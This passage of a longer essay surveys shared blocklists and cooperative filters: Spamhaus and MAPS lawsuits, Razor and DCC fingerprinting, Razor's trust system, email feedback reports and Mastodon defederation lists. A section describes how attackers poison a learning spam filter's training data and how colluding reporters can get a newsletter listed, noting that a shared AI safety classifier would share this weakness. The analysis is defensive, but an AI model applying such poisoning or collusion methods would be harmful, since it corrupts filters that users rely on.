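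The critics have the better argument, mainly because of the incentives. An operator that charges subscribers loses money if its list blocks too much legitimate mail, while an operator that charges listed senders can earn money from a mistake. Seven days is also a long time for a shop that needs to send order confirmations. UCEPROTECT's defence is weakest for its broader lists, which cover whole blocks of addresses or a provider's entire network, because a listed customer cannot stop spam that somebody else is sending.

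### How Spamhaus became hard to avoid

Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in London in 1998. By 2006 press reports credited it with protecting 650 million email users. Small mail servers could use it for free, and it did well in the 2008 university study. Internet providers told Spamhaus which of their addresses should never send mail directly, and Spamhaus also took in data from other lists. When the Composite Blocking List retired in 2021, Spamhaus already included its data. Spamhaus told users to switch but kept the old address working, which made the closure much less disruptive than Osirusoft's.

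Spamhaus' *Query the legacy DNSBLs via Hetzner* says that the free public servers are for small-scale, non-commercial use, and that staff measure each user's queries against a fair-use policy. Staff cannot do this when many customers of a hosting company such as Hetzner send queries through the same DNS servers, so Spamhaus blocks those queries. Customers can get a free personal key instead, but the key lets Spamhaus connect queries to a registered user, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep traffic data private.

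Enforcing these limits can cause the same failure as a wildcard. Spamhaus introduced codes for refused queries, but mail software that treats every answer as a listing would reject all mail when it received one of these codes, even though the blocklist was working. In 2022 Spamhaus Technology's *If you query Spamhaus Projects' DNSBLs via Amazon Web Services' DNS* warned Amazon's customers to change their settings or risk disruption.

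In March 2013 Spamhaus survived an attack far larger than the one that had ended Osirusoft. The attack began soon after Spamhaus listed CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting provider. The attackers sent short DNS queries to badly configured servers around the world and forged Spamhaus's address as the sender, so the servers sent their much longer answers to Spamhaus. The traffic reportedly peaked at about 300 gigabits per second, three times the largest attack previously made public. Spamhaus hired Cloudflare to spread the traffic across its global network, and other companies also helped. CyberBunker's owner, Sven Olaf Kamphuis, was later convicted for his part in the attack.

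Smaller operators are much less likely than large, well-connected ones to survive this kind of attack. Shore (2003), in *Another DNS blacklist is taken down*, reported that Compu.net was closing its list after attacks had taken down three others. Compu.net feared for its main business, and somebody had already sent spam in its name, which led some administrators to block its mail. Each closure leaves subscribers with fewer alternatives. A small cooperative of AI deployers would need a way to distribute its lists that did not depend on one volunteer's server.

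### Lawsuits over listings

MAPS wanted to be sued, and published a page called "How to Sue Us", because it was confident of winning and hoped to create useful precedents. The results in 2000 and 2001 were mixed. Computerworld's *Judge blocks Yesmail.com blacklisting* (2000) reported that a federal judge in Chicago temporarily barred MAPS from listing the email marketer Yesmail. Yesmail ended the case a month later by agreeing to use only fully verified mailing lists. Internet News' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* describes a similar order in another marketer's favour. But a court in Massachusetts refused an injunction to Media3, an internet provider that MAPS had called "spam-friendly". McCullagh's *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* (2001) reported that the judge doubted the description was defamatory because it appeared accurate.

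The best-documented case is e360 Insight's suit against Spamhaus. In December 2003 Spamhaus added e360, an Illinois email marketing company run by David Linhardt, to a register of spammers that at least three internet providers had expelled. e360 said no provider had ever expelled it, and in 2006 it sued for defamation and for interference with its existing and future business.

Spamhaus first answered the complaint and argued that an Illinois court had no authority over a British organisation. Then it withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself. Judge Charles Kocoras warned its lawyer that a loss was now a "dead-bang certainty". In September he awarded e360 the full $11,715,000 that Linhardt had claimed in a sworn statement: $2,465,000 for contracts and $9,250,000 for the lost value of the business. He also prohibited Spamhaus from listing e360 again unless it had clear and convincing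 evidence that the company had broken US law.

e360 then asked the court to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended. Kocoras refused, partly because this would also have stopped Spamhaus's lawful activities. If he had agreed, a dispute over one company's listing could have cut off every mail server that queried Spamhaus under that name.

In *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (Ripple, 2007), the appeal court upheld the judgment that Spamhaus was liable because Spamhaus had knowingly given up its defence. The court threw out the damages because Linhardt's statement was not enough evidence for them, and it also threw out the injunction. The liability judgment established only that the original listing was false. It did not entitle e360 to permanent protection if Spamhaus later found new evidence, or justify replacing Spamhaus's own criteria with a test based on US law.

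e360 raised its estimate to $135 million before the trial over damages, then claimed $122 million at the trial and $30 million in its final argument. In 2010 Judge Kocoras awarded $27,002: $27,000 on one claim, for one month's payments from three customers, and a dollar on each of the other two. Both sides appealed. In September 2011 Judge Hamilton, in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, reduced the total to $3, one dollar for each claim, because the $27,000 was revenue and e360 had not shown how much of it would have been profit.

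Spamhaus (2011) called this a victory, which is fair as far as the money goes, but the judgment on liability stood and no court examined whether the listing was correct. *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says Spamhaus had a viable defence under Section 230, a US law that protects some filtering decisions, but no court tested it. Other operators can therefore learn little from the case about whether their listings are lawful, though it does show that ignoring a foreign lawsuit can be expensive. A law firm worked on Spamhaus's appeal for free, which a hobbyist with a blocklist could not count on.

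### Whether subscribers choose freely

Critics object that a private operator can cut a business off from its customers without a hearing. Operators reply that they only publish opinions, and that an administrator can stop using a list at any time by deleting a line from the settings. Lewis and Sergeant agree and add that administrators remain responsible for their own filtering. Hamilton noted in his 2011 opinion that Spamhaus did not itself block any email, although the court was discussing what evidence e360 could demand, not whether Spamhaus was liable.

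The dispute between MAPS and Harris Interactive, a market research company, is a good test of this reply. MAPS listed Harris in 2000, and the large internet providers that used the RBL began blocking its mail. Harris lost contact with 2.7 million of the 6.6 million people on its survey panel, or about 41%, according to Chief Marketer's *AOL Restores Service to Harris; Harris Loses Round to Get Off RBL*. Harris sued MAPS and a dozen providers. Chief Marketer's *Split Decision* reports that some of the providers decided Harris was not a spammer and accepted its mail again while it was still on the list. After AOL and Microsoft did so, Harris could reach 98.3% of its panel, according to its vice president in Naraine's *Jabs Traded, Slugfest Ends* (2000).

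This supports the operators on one point, since the providers could overrule MAPS. But the providers made that choice, and Harris suffered the consequences. Harris recovered almost all its panel after two companies changed their minds, and it had the money to take them to court. A small business would probably have had to accept MAPS's conditions. The operators' reply is therefore much weaker when a few companies handle most mailboxes and use the same list.

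Subscribers also have less freedom than the reply suggests. In the 2008 university data, a server that switched from Spamhaus to SpamCop would have caught about as much spam but flagged nearly four times as much legitimate mail. Administrators also may not know when to leave a list, because recipients never see the rejected messages and so can't report that they wanted them. Some servers were still querying Osirusoft in 2008, probably not because their administrators had considered the matter and chosen to stay.

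An operator can also use its subscribers' mail filters to put pressure on somebody who has sent no spam. In 2007 Spamhaus asked nic.at, the registry for Austrian domain names, to suspend several domains used to steal bank customers' details. The registry replied that Austrian law did not allow this without proof that the owners had registered under false identities. Spamhaus then listed the registry's mail server for several days, under a published policy against organisations that knowingly support spammers for profit. The domains were harmful and eventually disappeared, but every administrator whose server rejected mail from listed addresses had become involved in a dispute about Austrian law, most likely without knowing it. RFC 6471 would not have prevented this, because Spamhaus had published the rule it applied.

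## Email cooperatives that share message fingerprints

From the late 1990s, some mail operators pooled evidence about individual messages, whereas address blocklists treat all mail from a listed server alike. Spammers send much the same text to thousands of people, so the first few recipients who recognise it can warn the rest without judging the sender.

### Vipul's Razor

Vipul Ved Prakash had this idea in 1996, when spam began to arrive through his modem, and released it two years later as a free program called Vipul's Razor. In 2001 he co-founded a company, Cloudmark, to develop the technology, and Razor got a major update, Razor2. (He later co-founded Together AI, a company that works with open-weight models.) Prakash and O'Donnell (2005), in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*, explain how the network handles a message:

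1. The recipient's software computes several fingerprints of the message, each 14 to 20 bytes long.
2. It looks them up in the catalogue, the network's database of known spam. If it finds a match, it filters the message.
3. If it finds none, the message goes through. A recipient who thinks it is spam can then report its fingerprints. Recipients can also revoke a listing by reporting that a message was legitimate.
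4. The network adds a reported fingerprint to the catalogue only after several reporters whom it trusts have agreed.

The reports contain none of the message's text, so users can warn strangers about a message without showing it to them. The operators wanted these reports to come from people. Razor's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2005) asks users not to connect automatic spam detectors to the network, with an exception for trap addresses. This was sensible because a repeated error in a popular detector could otherwise have spread to everyone.

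### Exact and fuzzy fingerprints

An exact fingerprint changes completely if anything in the message changes. Take these two messages:

- "Claim your free prize today by clicking the link below"
- "Claim your free prize now by clicking the link below"

A spammer can defeat exact fingerprints with a program that puts a random word or number into every copy of an advertisement. Any reader can see that the copies are the same advertisement, but their exact fingerprints have nothing in common, so each recipient reports a fingerprint that nobody else will see.

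Similar texts have similar fuzzy fingerprints. Rspamd, a free spam filter, compares overlapping sequences of three words. Each of the two messages above contains eight sequences, and the first message's begin with "claim your free" and "your free prize". The messages share five of their 11 different sequences, or 45%, because a changed word affects only the three sequences that include it. In a message of 100 different words, the same change would leave 95 of 101 sequences in common, or 94%. Rspamd reduces the sequences to 32 numbers, and messages that share most of their sequences usually share most of their numbers. It uses exact fingerprints for images and attachments.

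A spammer has to make changes throughout the text to escape a fuzzy fingerprint, but a looser fingerprint is also more likely to match legitimate mail. Prakash and O'Donnell measure both properties. "Multiplicity" is how well one fingerprint covers the variants of a spam message, and "cross-class collision" is how often spam and legitimate mail produce the same fingerprint. Their extreme case is using the sending server as the fingerprint, which would match every variant of a campaign but also all the legitimate mail from that server. By 2005 Cloudmark used six fingerprinting methods, and the free Razor program included two of them.

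Legitimate messages can also share a small part with spam. In a late 2024 discussion, *List messages going to SPAM*, Peter suspected that a single footer line had caused Razor to flag a software mailing list's messages. Another participant believed Razor had for some time fingerprinted little except web addresses. If so, one wrongly listed link would affect every message containing it, much as a blocklist entry affects every message from the listed address.

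### Counting copies with DCC

Paul Vixie, who had helped start the first DNS blocklist, also had the idea for the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses (DCC). Vernon Schryver's company Rhyolite Software developed the program, and mail servers have used it since the winter of 2000–2001. A checksum is another name for a fingerprint. DCC's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses* describes a system that only counts copies of messages, so nobody has to decide that a message is spam.

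Suppose a message arrives for five people at one company. The company's mail server sends the message's checksums and the number 5 to a DCC server, which adds 5 to its total and returns the result. If 40 other companies have also reported five recipients each, the total is 205. A company with a limit of 100 would reject the message, unless the sender is on its list of exceptions. DCC servers exchange the checksums of bulk mail, so the total can include recipients all over the world.

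The total measures how many people received a message, not whether they wanted it. Mailing lists and order confirmations can have very high totals. DCC's manual therefore requires users to either exempt the bulk mail they want or treat a high total as only one part of a spam score. DCC's FAQ tells users who complain about false positives that they are probably not seeing any, because the messages really were bulk. The counter is working correctly in those cases, but rejecting a newsletter that the recipient wanted is still a mistake.

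The manual treats false reports similarly. An angry recipient can claim that a message went to a million people, but the developers don't consider this a problem, since users must exempt legitimate bulk mail anyway. This argument works for a newsletter that the recipient has already exempted. It is weaker for a new shop's first order confirmation, or for a message to a dozen people when one of them exaggerates the count, because recipients can't exempt a sender they haven't heard of yet.

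DCC also has no central procedure for delisting. Senders must contact the mail system that rejected their message, and DCC warns that people who send it removal requests may end up on a blacklist. This leaves the decision with recipients, but a sender rejected by 50 companies has to contact each one.

DCC avoided two other problems that DNS blocklists had. First, if its servers stop responding, the user's software waits a few seconds and delivers the mail, so a failure lets in spam rather than blocking all mail. Second, its licence is free only to organisations that take part in the global network and do not sell filtering to others. Volunteers, including a university in Vienna and several Italian research institutes, run public servers for mail systems that handle fewer than 100,000 messages a day. Larger systems are expected to run their own.

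DCC's checksums provide limited privacy. Someone who already has the text of a message can compute its checksums and find out whether a DCC user received it. They can also test guesses about the sender. Users can exempt a message so that their software does not report its checksums.

There is little independent evidence of how much spam either system caught. According to its FAQ, Razor caught 75% to 90%. By DCC's suggested calculation, if 80% of all mail is spam and DCC marks 70% of all mail, it catches 88% of the spam. But this assumes that everything DCC marks is spam. If a seventh of the marked mail were wanted bulk mail, DCC would catch only 75% of the spam.

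Pyzor is a third, smaller system for looking up message fingerprints in a shared database. Egressif's *Spam filtering* compares all three and advises administrators to use them as part of a score, never as the only reason to block a message.

### How Razor decides whom to trust

Razor depended on its users' judgement, which was sometimes poor. In January 2002 Erich Schubert complained on a mailing list for Debian, a free operating system, that Razor had repeatedly classified Debian security advisories as spam. People were already discussing a rating system for users who reported spam. As a quick fix, Schubert suggested blocking only messages that at least two people had reported.

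Razor2's rating system is called the Trust Evaluation System. A longer version of Prakash and O'Donnell's article, Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, describes it in the most detail. New reporters start with a trust level of zero. When the system began, only a few people hand-picked by the developers had a high level.

The system weights each report for or against a fingerprint by the reporter's trust level. It updates its confidence in the fingerprint after every report and adds the fingerprint to the catalogue when confidence passes a threshold. If trusted users then revoke the listing and confidence drops below the threshold, the system removes the fingerprint immediately.

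Reporters gain trust when highly trusted people agree with them. When a fingerprint reaches high confidence, the system gives a small reward to one of the first people who reported it. This favours people who report early and correctly, and over time the first few reports become a good guide to what everyone else will think. Reporters who disagree with the trusted majority lose trust, and the penalties are larger than the rewards.

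Some fingerprints kept moving back and forth across the threshold, mostly those of newsletters that some trusted users wanted and others did not. Cloudmark changed the system to detect this pattern and mark the fingerprint as contested, so that each recipient's software could classify the message by other means. The same rule protects legitimate messages that happen to share a fingerprint with spam.

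Cloudmark did not publish the exact formula or tell users their ratings. Marc P. (2003) asked on a Razor mailing list whether one person could get EFFector, a digital rights group's newsletter, labelled as spam, and whether the rules were secret. *Trusting Spam Reporters*, a later study of the same approach, also found that few details were available. Secrecy makes the system harder to attack, but publishers cannot check whether their newsletters were treated fairly.

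### When false reporters can list a newsletter

A simplified example, with invented numbers and no contested label, shows what the system can withstand. Suppose the system adds a fingerprint to the catalogue when the total trust of people who call the message spam exceeds the total trust of those who call it legitimate by at least 50 points. A group of colluding reporters wants to block one issue of a newsletter.

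| Colluding reporters | Readers who object | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with 0 points each | None | 0 | Not listed |
| 20 with 5 points each | None yet | 100 | Listed |
| 20 with 5 points each | 6 with 10 points each | 40 | Removed |
| 20 with 5 points each | 2 with 10 points each | 80 | Stays listed |

Anyone can create a thousand new accounts, so each account starts with zero trust, which makes new accounts worth very little and the thousand achieve nothing. After somebody reported a PostgreSQL mailing list to Razor as spam in 2003, Vivek Khera wrote that some people made such reports on purpose, and that Razor could ignore them only "until they make new IDs".

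Twenty accounts with some trust can get the newsletter listed, but six trusted readers can reverse the listing. The colluders then lose trust and have to earn it again. If each reward were worth 0.1 points, they would need 1,000 successful early reports to get back to 100 points. Cloudmark argues that this forces attackers to behave like good users for a long time. Spammers may be able to earn trust more easily than that, because they know about their own campaigns before anyone else and could report them first.

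The last row is the most worrying because a small newsletter may have only two trusted readers, who can't outweigh the colluding group. Since trust depends on agreement, the system might reward the colluders and penalise the honest readers. The scheme therefore works best for messages with many trusted recipients who bother to object. The attackers would normally have to start again with the next issue because its text would be different, unless the fingerprint covered a footer or link that appears in every issue.

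A newsletter can also be flagged as spam without any coordinated false reporting. Rspamd's *Usage of fuzzy hashes* warns that people complain about newsletters they signed up for, and that many do not distinguish between the "Delete" and "Mark as Spam" buttons. Rspamd therefore raises the spam score gradually as complaints accumulate. In its example, one complaint adds 14% of the full score, ten add 88% and twenty add 99%. One mistaken complaint does little harm, but twenty complaints could come from only 0.04% of a newsletter's 50,000 readers. Operators can reduce the problem by giving more weight to complaints that a person has checked.

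### Poisoned training data

A false report to Razor affects only messages with a matching fingerprint. Poisoning a filter that learns from its users' mail can do much more damage, because the filter applies what it learns to messages nobody has reported. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 for an organisation that regularly trains one filter on everybody's mail. They used SpamBayes, a free filter that learns which words are typical of spam.

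An attacker can send spam full of ordinary words. When recipients correctly label it as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and begins to misclassify legitimate mail. In one test with a training set of 10,000 messages, about 100 attack messages, or 1%, were enough to make the filter useless to most people. The attack messages were so long that when they made up 2% of the set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together. A limit on length would probably have made the attack harder.

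Nobody in this attack submits a false label. A reputation system like Razor's would therefore not help, because every reporter is honest and correct.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures the effect of each message before using it. It trains a small filter with and without the message, compares the errors on 50 other messages, and discards the new one if it causes too many. The defence caught all the attack messages of this kind and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it failed against a narrower attack that tries to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, because a test on old mail cannot show damage to a message that has not arrived yet. Deployers who trained a shared safety classifier on one another's reports would have the same weakness.

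### Sending complaints back to the source

Fingerprints help other recipients avoid a message, but they don't stop the sender. Mail providers use feedback loops for that. If a web host's customer sends spam and a recipient at another provider reports it, that provider can notify the host, which can identify the customer and close the account.

Providers originally used different formats, so anyone who received reports had to write separate software for each. Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy (2010), in *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports*, introduced a common one, also known as RFC 5965. Each report covers one message and has three parts:

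- an explanation for human readers;
- a section for software, which must give the type of report, the program that created it and the version of the format, and can add details such as the sender's address and the time of arrival;
- the original message, or at least its complete header.

The third part is the main evidence. Shafranovich and colleagues recommend including the whole message unchanged, because edits can hinder an investigation, though they recognise that some operators will remove details for privacy or legal reasons. The full message gives the recipient far more to check than a fingerprint would, but an AI deployer who followed this practice would have to hand over a user's prompt.

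The standard requires recipients not to assume that a report's claims are accurate, and it does not specify where to send reports or how senders and recipients come to trust each other. *Creation and Use of Email Feedback Reports* (Falk and Kucherawy, 2012) later offered advice on procedures for mailbox providers of any size.

### From volunteers to large companies

Cloudmark built a large business on Razor's method and at one point filtered spam for about 180 million people. It now belongs to Proofpoint, which closed the SORBS blocklist in 2024. Cloudmark kept Razor available for free, unlike MAPS, which cut off free users. According to Apache SpamAssassin, Razor uses the same database as Cloudmark's paying customers.

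But people who want to be removed from that database now depend on the company. On 2 October 2025 Quillen (2025), in *Delist Domain Request*, asked on Razor's support page for a business's domain to be removed, and a week later still could not send email. Cloudmark's staff replied that the request had to come through Keap, whose software the business used to send its mail. When Denisov (2025) posted *Request for Removal from Razor2 Filter* on the same page, staff explained that they had blocked a domain because of text messages sent to phones without a way to opt out. According to Razor's FAQ twenty years earlier, Razor checked only the content of messages, and people in this position had probably misconfigured their mail system.

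Free alternatives still exist, but some depend on very few people and machines. On 18 October 2025 the hosting company Hetzner blocked the server behind Rspamd's public fingerprint service because it mistook normal traffic for an attack, although the developers had already explained the traffic to Hetzner three times. Rspamd's *Incident Disclosure* (2025) estimates that the block affected hundreds of thousands of users and probably let more spam through. Donors helped the developers restore the service by 10 November.

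The largest mailbox providers have much less need for a cooperative. A company with millions of mailboxes receives many copies of each campaign and gets complaints from its users, so it can compare messages and rate the reliability of reporters internally. *Trusting Spam Reporters* tested such a rating system on complaints from a large provider's users. The owner of a closed AI service has the same advantage over a small deployer.

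Harris Interactive's dispute with MAPS suggests that email was already concentrated among a few providers in 2000, since Harris could reach almost all of its survey panel again once AOL and Microsoft stopped blocking its email. But this evidence covers only one company's panel and is too old to show how mailboxes are divided among providers today.

It is harder to establish whether large providers and shared filters treat small mail servers worse. In an informal survey, EFF (2004) found that spam filters caused trouble for email lists ranging from a Berkeley high school parents' group to MoveOn, which had lists with two million subscribers. That suggests large size didn't guarantee delivery, but the survey covered list owners, who may not have run their own servers.

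Small operators have a particular problem when they rent machines from a large cloud company. Stakhov (2025), in *Question about the current status of the public fuzzy service*, told users who got no reply from Rspamd's restored service that they had either sent too many queries or had "bad neighbours", citing Amazon's cloud as an example. A careful administrator can thus lose access to a shared filter because of other customers on the same cloud. DCC, however, reserves its free public servers for small mail systems. To find out whether small servers get worse treatment overall, researchers would have to send the same messages from small servers and large providers and compare how many reached the inbox.

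## Shared server blocklists on Mastodon

The fediverse is a network of thousands of independently run social media servers that exchange posts through a common standard called ActivityPub, so people on one server can follow and reply to people on the others. Mastodon is the most popular software for running such a server.

If a user harasses people on another server, only the administrator of the harasser's server can delete the posts or close the account. The victims' administrator can ask for this, ignore the problem, or block the harasser's whole server. Many administrators take their blocks from shared lists, as mail operators do.

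### What a server block stops

Defederation is an administrator's decision to stop exchanging posts with another server. Suppose Alice has an account on garden.example, Bob has one on loud.example, and they follow each other.

1. The administrator of garden.example enters loud.example in the server's settings and chooses "suspend", the strictest option.
2. The two servers stop exchanging posts, so Alice and Bob can no longer see or answer each other.
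3. Mastodon deletes its records of the blocked server. Alice loses Bob as a follower and no longer follows him. If the administrator lifts the block later, they have to follow each other again.

Bob can still talk to everybody on loud.example and on any server that has not blocked it. One block therefore affects him little, but a blocklist that hundreds of servers import could isolate everyone on loud.example, including people who never broke a rule.

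Administrators can also choose "limit", which hides a server's posts from everyone except people who follow the accounts that posted them. *Domain Blocks*, a reference for developers, also lists settings for refusing only a server's media or only the abuse reports it sends. An administrator can attach a public comment to each block and a private one for the other moderators.

### How administrators build and adopt lists

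In 2019, the FediHealth project began suggesting blocks based on the policies of servers an administrator already trusted. Since early 2023, Mastodon administrators have been able to upload a file that suspends or limits hundreds of servers at once, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse*. Many also watch #FediBlock, a hashtag the artist Marcia X created for publicly reporting bad experiences with servers.

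*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared five well-known lists. Two of them are published by IFTAS, an organisation that supports the fediverse's mostly volunteer moderators.

| List | How a server gets onto it |
|---|---|
| Seirdy Tier-0 | At least 15 of 27 source lists include it, though the curator can overrule them |
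| FediNuke | The same curator picks the most severe and notorious entries from Tier-0 |
| Garden Fence | The server sunny.garden and others block it, and the curator reviews it |
| CARIAD | At least 51% of the sources block it, and IFTAS reviews it |
| IFTAS-DNI ("do not interact") | IFTAS selects it from CARIAD as a server that everyone should block |

All five combine other people's blocks with a curator's judgement, in different proportions. A curator working alone can act quickly but may be biased or badly informed. Requiring a minimum number of blocks, such as 15 of 27, protects subscribers from one person's mistake, but the list will miss a harmful server until many administrators have noticed it. Severity tiers let a cautious administrator adopt only the short list.

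Seirdy's documentation, *fediverse blocklists*, recommends the FediNuke blocklist to sceptics and advises people who run a server for many others to review the Tier-0 blocklist before importing it. Fedi.Tips' *How to block (defederate) a server on Mastodon* warns that a list with no stated method may be unreliable.

### A threshold list with seven sources

Suppose a curator collects the blocklists of seven servers and lists every server that at least four of them block. Each of the seven blocks 10% of harmless servers and 60% of harmful ones. These rates are invented to illustrate how much the result depends on whether the seven decide separately.

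| How the seven sources decide | Blocks needed | Harmless servers listed, per 1,000 | Harmful servers listed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separately | 4 of 7 | 3 | 710 |
| All separately | 2 of 7 | 150 | 981 |
| Two copy a third | 4 of 7 | 34 | 636 |
| Three copy one another | 4 of 7 | 93 | 920 |
| Two copy a third, and the curator counts the three as one | 3 of 5 | 9 | 683 |

If all seven sources decide separately, the list includes 3 of every 1,000 harmless servers, while a single source would block 100. The list also catches more of the harmful servers than any single source does. With a threshold of two, it would catch nearly all the harmful servers but also include 150 of every 1,000 harmless ones.

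Now suppose servers B and C import all their blocks from server A. Each of A's mistakes counts three times, so if A blocks a harmless server, the curator will list it if just one of the other four also blocks it, which has a probability of 34%. The list now includes about twelve times as many harmless servers as before. It also includes fewer harmful ones, because each harmful server that A misses loses three votes. If A, B and C all import from one another, a mistake by any of them becomes three votes.

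The sources can also import the finished list. Suppose four of the seven block spam.example, the curator lists it, and the other three import the entry. If three of the original four later remove their blocks, spam.example still has four votes and stays on the list, although three of those votes were copied from the list itself.

A curator can correct for copying by counting the three servers as one vote, as in the last row, but only if the curator knows where each block came from. Outsiders cannot check this for Tier-0 or Garden Fence, because their curators withhold the names of the source lists. Withholding the names may protect the sources from retaliation, but it also prevents subscribers from telling whether 15 matching lists represent 15 separate decisions or only two. AI deployers who pooled their blocklists of malicious model files would have the same problem if most of them relied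 on one company's scanner.

### What servers disclose about their blocks

Zhang and colleagues also looked for blocklists on the public "About" pages of 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 (20%) published their blocks, and 169 of those gave reasons. About 45% of servers with 1,000 or more users published their lists, compared with 14% of those with 10 to 24 users. A threshold list built from public records would therefore give large servers more than their share of the votes.

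Of the 169 servers that gave reasons for blocking others, 70% mentioned spam, 50% harassment or trolling, and 38% hate speech. Most administrators would probably want to block for those reasons. But 24% mentioned Facebook or its owner Meta, and 22% mentioned adult content, which are closer to matters of preference. An administrator who imports a list of server names without the reasons cannot tell which were blocked for spam and which for adult content.

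Some of the shared lists are better documented than others. Seirdy publishes evidence, known as "receipts", for many entries, while Zhang and colleagues found no account of how IFTAS makes its decisions for IFTAS-DNI. Several curators admit to biases. Garden Fence relies heavily on English-language sources, and CARIAD relies heavily on views from richer countries. Tier-0 is slow to change because its curator checks entries by hand.

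Zhang and colleagues also examined four tools that people use alongside the lists. FediCheck applies the IFTAS lists to a server automatically. FediBlockHole downloads lists from several sources, combines them and updates a server's blocks. Administrators use Fediseer to vouch for or censure other servers, and The Bad Space is a searchable catalogue of servers that at least two communities have flagged. Fediseer and The Bad Space provide information but do not block anything themselves.

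### How moderators use other people's lists

The 12 moderators Zhang and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much harm a wrong block does. One said a mistaken block is "not the end of the world", because people can get in touch and the moderator can look into it. Another said when a known bad server stayed unblocked, its users harassed people a few months later and the block became necessary anyway. Others worried more about overblocking. One refused to apply someone else's moral judgement to a whole community, and another feared that people would make false reports against queer users, as they have on larger platforms.

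The argument that mistaken blocks are easy to fix holds only if somebody notices them. People will notice when a friend on another server disappears, but nobody will complain about a friendship that a block prevented from starting. Mistaken blocks of new servers are especially likely to go unnoticed, because few people elsewhere know anyone on them.

Moderators still turn to automation because they lack time. Four of the 12 mentioned using FediCheck, and one said that moderators of a small server like theirs had no time to do the work by hand. Even moderators who distrusted shared lists sometimes used them. One would consider importing a list if neo-Nazi servers appeared faster than the moderator could review them.

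Thresholds can also leave minorities without protection. One interviewee pointed out that IFTAS built CARIAD from the blocks of the most-used servers and had warned that the list would not protect Black, Asian and trans communities. If most sources do not notice or care about a kind of abuse, a list that requires a majority will omit the servers responsible for it, even if every source is accurate about everything else.

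The moderators wanted more information with each entry, including its date, its source, the reason for it, and whether a server had inherited it from another list. One wanted to know how many of their own users followed accounts on a server before blocking it. Others asked for votes among a server's own moderators, a public list of suspected servers where moderators could vote and comment, and a way to share blocks privately among servers run by the same person. Most also liked filters that sorted entries into categories such as spam and harassment. The evidence that moderators want these filters is weaker than the evidence for voting, because they suggested voting themselves but had just seen the filters in the researchers' prototype.

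### What happened to users after a block

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied how blocks affect the people they separate, which interviews cannot show. They collected 7,445 public records of defederation and about 104 million public posts, mostly by checking servers every day between April 2021 and May 2022.

The study could use only 214 of the blocks. Each block had to have a known exact date, last at least 92 days, and involve active users who had previously replied to somebody on the other server. This left 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that had blocked them. The study matched each account with one that no block had affected and that had similar numbers of posts and replies and a home server of similar size.

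The study then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. The median account on a blocked server made 18.5 posts in the week before the block and 13 in the week after. The median matched account made 20.5 posts in both weeks, so a general decline in posting does not explain the drop. Using a fuller statistical model, the study estimated that blocks reduced posting by about 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 31%.

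Median activity fell from 17 to 13 among accounts on the servers that did the blocking, and from 15 to 13 among the matched accounts. The estimated effect was an 8% drop, with an interval from a 22% drop to a 7% rise. The study's 150 accounts were too few to rule out a substantial loss, so Colglazier and colleagues go too far in suggesting that administrators can block another server without losing activity on their own.

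They also scored every post with Perspective, an automated classifier that estimates how likely a post is to be toxic. They found no measurable increase or decrease in toxicity on either side. The classifier may have missed some kinds of abuse, and the researchers could not see private messages.

The study measured the toxicity of what people wrote, not of what reached their targets, so its toxicity result isn't evidence that blocks don't work. If Bob kept writing the same insults but Alice no longer received them, his score would stay the same even though the block had worked for her.

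The findings also apply poorly to imported lists. Colglazier and colleagues studied people who had already talked to each other, and they note that many blocks are between servers with no known contact. A server that imports hundreds of entries mostly cuts connections that nobody was using, so the import probably disrupts its users less, and prevents less immediate harm, than the blocks in the study. The drop in posting on blocked servers has no obvious equivalent among AI deployers, who exchange no traffic.

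### The dispute over The Bad Space

The Bad Space collects warnings from communities especially concerned with racism, transphobia and ableism. In 2023 the designers of FSEP, a proposed safety tool for the fediverse, planned to accept blocklists from any source but to start with The Bad Space alone. Their plan set off a long and bitter argument.

Critics asked why a general tool should begin with this list. They complained that it included a disproportionate number of servers run by LGBTQ people, and some accused its developer of hating trans women. They also worried about defaults, and The Nexus of Privacy's *It's possible to talk about The Bad Space without being racist*, which is broadly sympathetic to the project, acknowledges that a product sometimes never gets beyond its first version, which would leave this list as the only one.

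Supporters replied that LGBTQ people run a large share of fediverse servers, so having many of their servers on the list did not prove bias. They also said that trans people had helped build the list, and that its developer, who is Black, had received days of racist abuse, partly over an action by one of the list's sources. One defender said that an administrator who asked politely about an unexpected listing might learn that it came from a database error. But this defender did not trust any individual to run a blocklist and expected people to use such lists against Black users.

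Numbers could have settled the argument about bias, but neither side seems to have had them. If LGBTQ people run 30% of comparable servers, it would be unremarkable for them to run 30% of the servers on a blocklist, but 60% would need explaining.

The concern about defaults was sound even if every entry was defensible. The Bad Space listed mastodon.social, a very large server run by Mastodon's developers. Two moderators in Zhang and colleagues' study also thought mastodon.social was badly moderated and wanted to block it, but doing so would have cut their users off from a huge number of people. A community that puts safety first might reasonably accept that loss, but an administrator who had merely installed a safety tool would not expect it. The Nexus of Privacy considered it unrealistic that the whole fediverse would adopt the list as a default, because Mastodon's developers were unlikely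 to ship software that blocked their own server.

### FIRES and the problem of corrections

A curator who removes a wrong entry has no easy way to undo the blocks it has already caused. If an administrator imports a list containing spam.example in March and the curator removes the entry in April, the April file just omits the name. The administrator's software cannot use that omission as grounds to lift the block, because the administrator might have added the same block independently. Seirdy warns that regular imports of Tier-0 miss retractions for this reason, and offers a separate list of retractions to people who use FediBlockHole.

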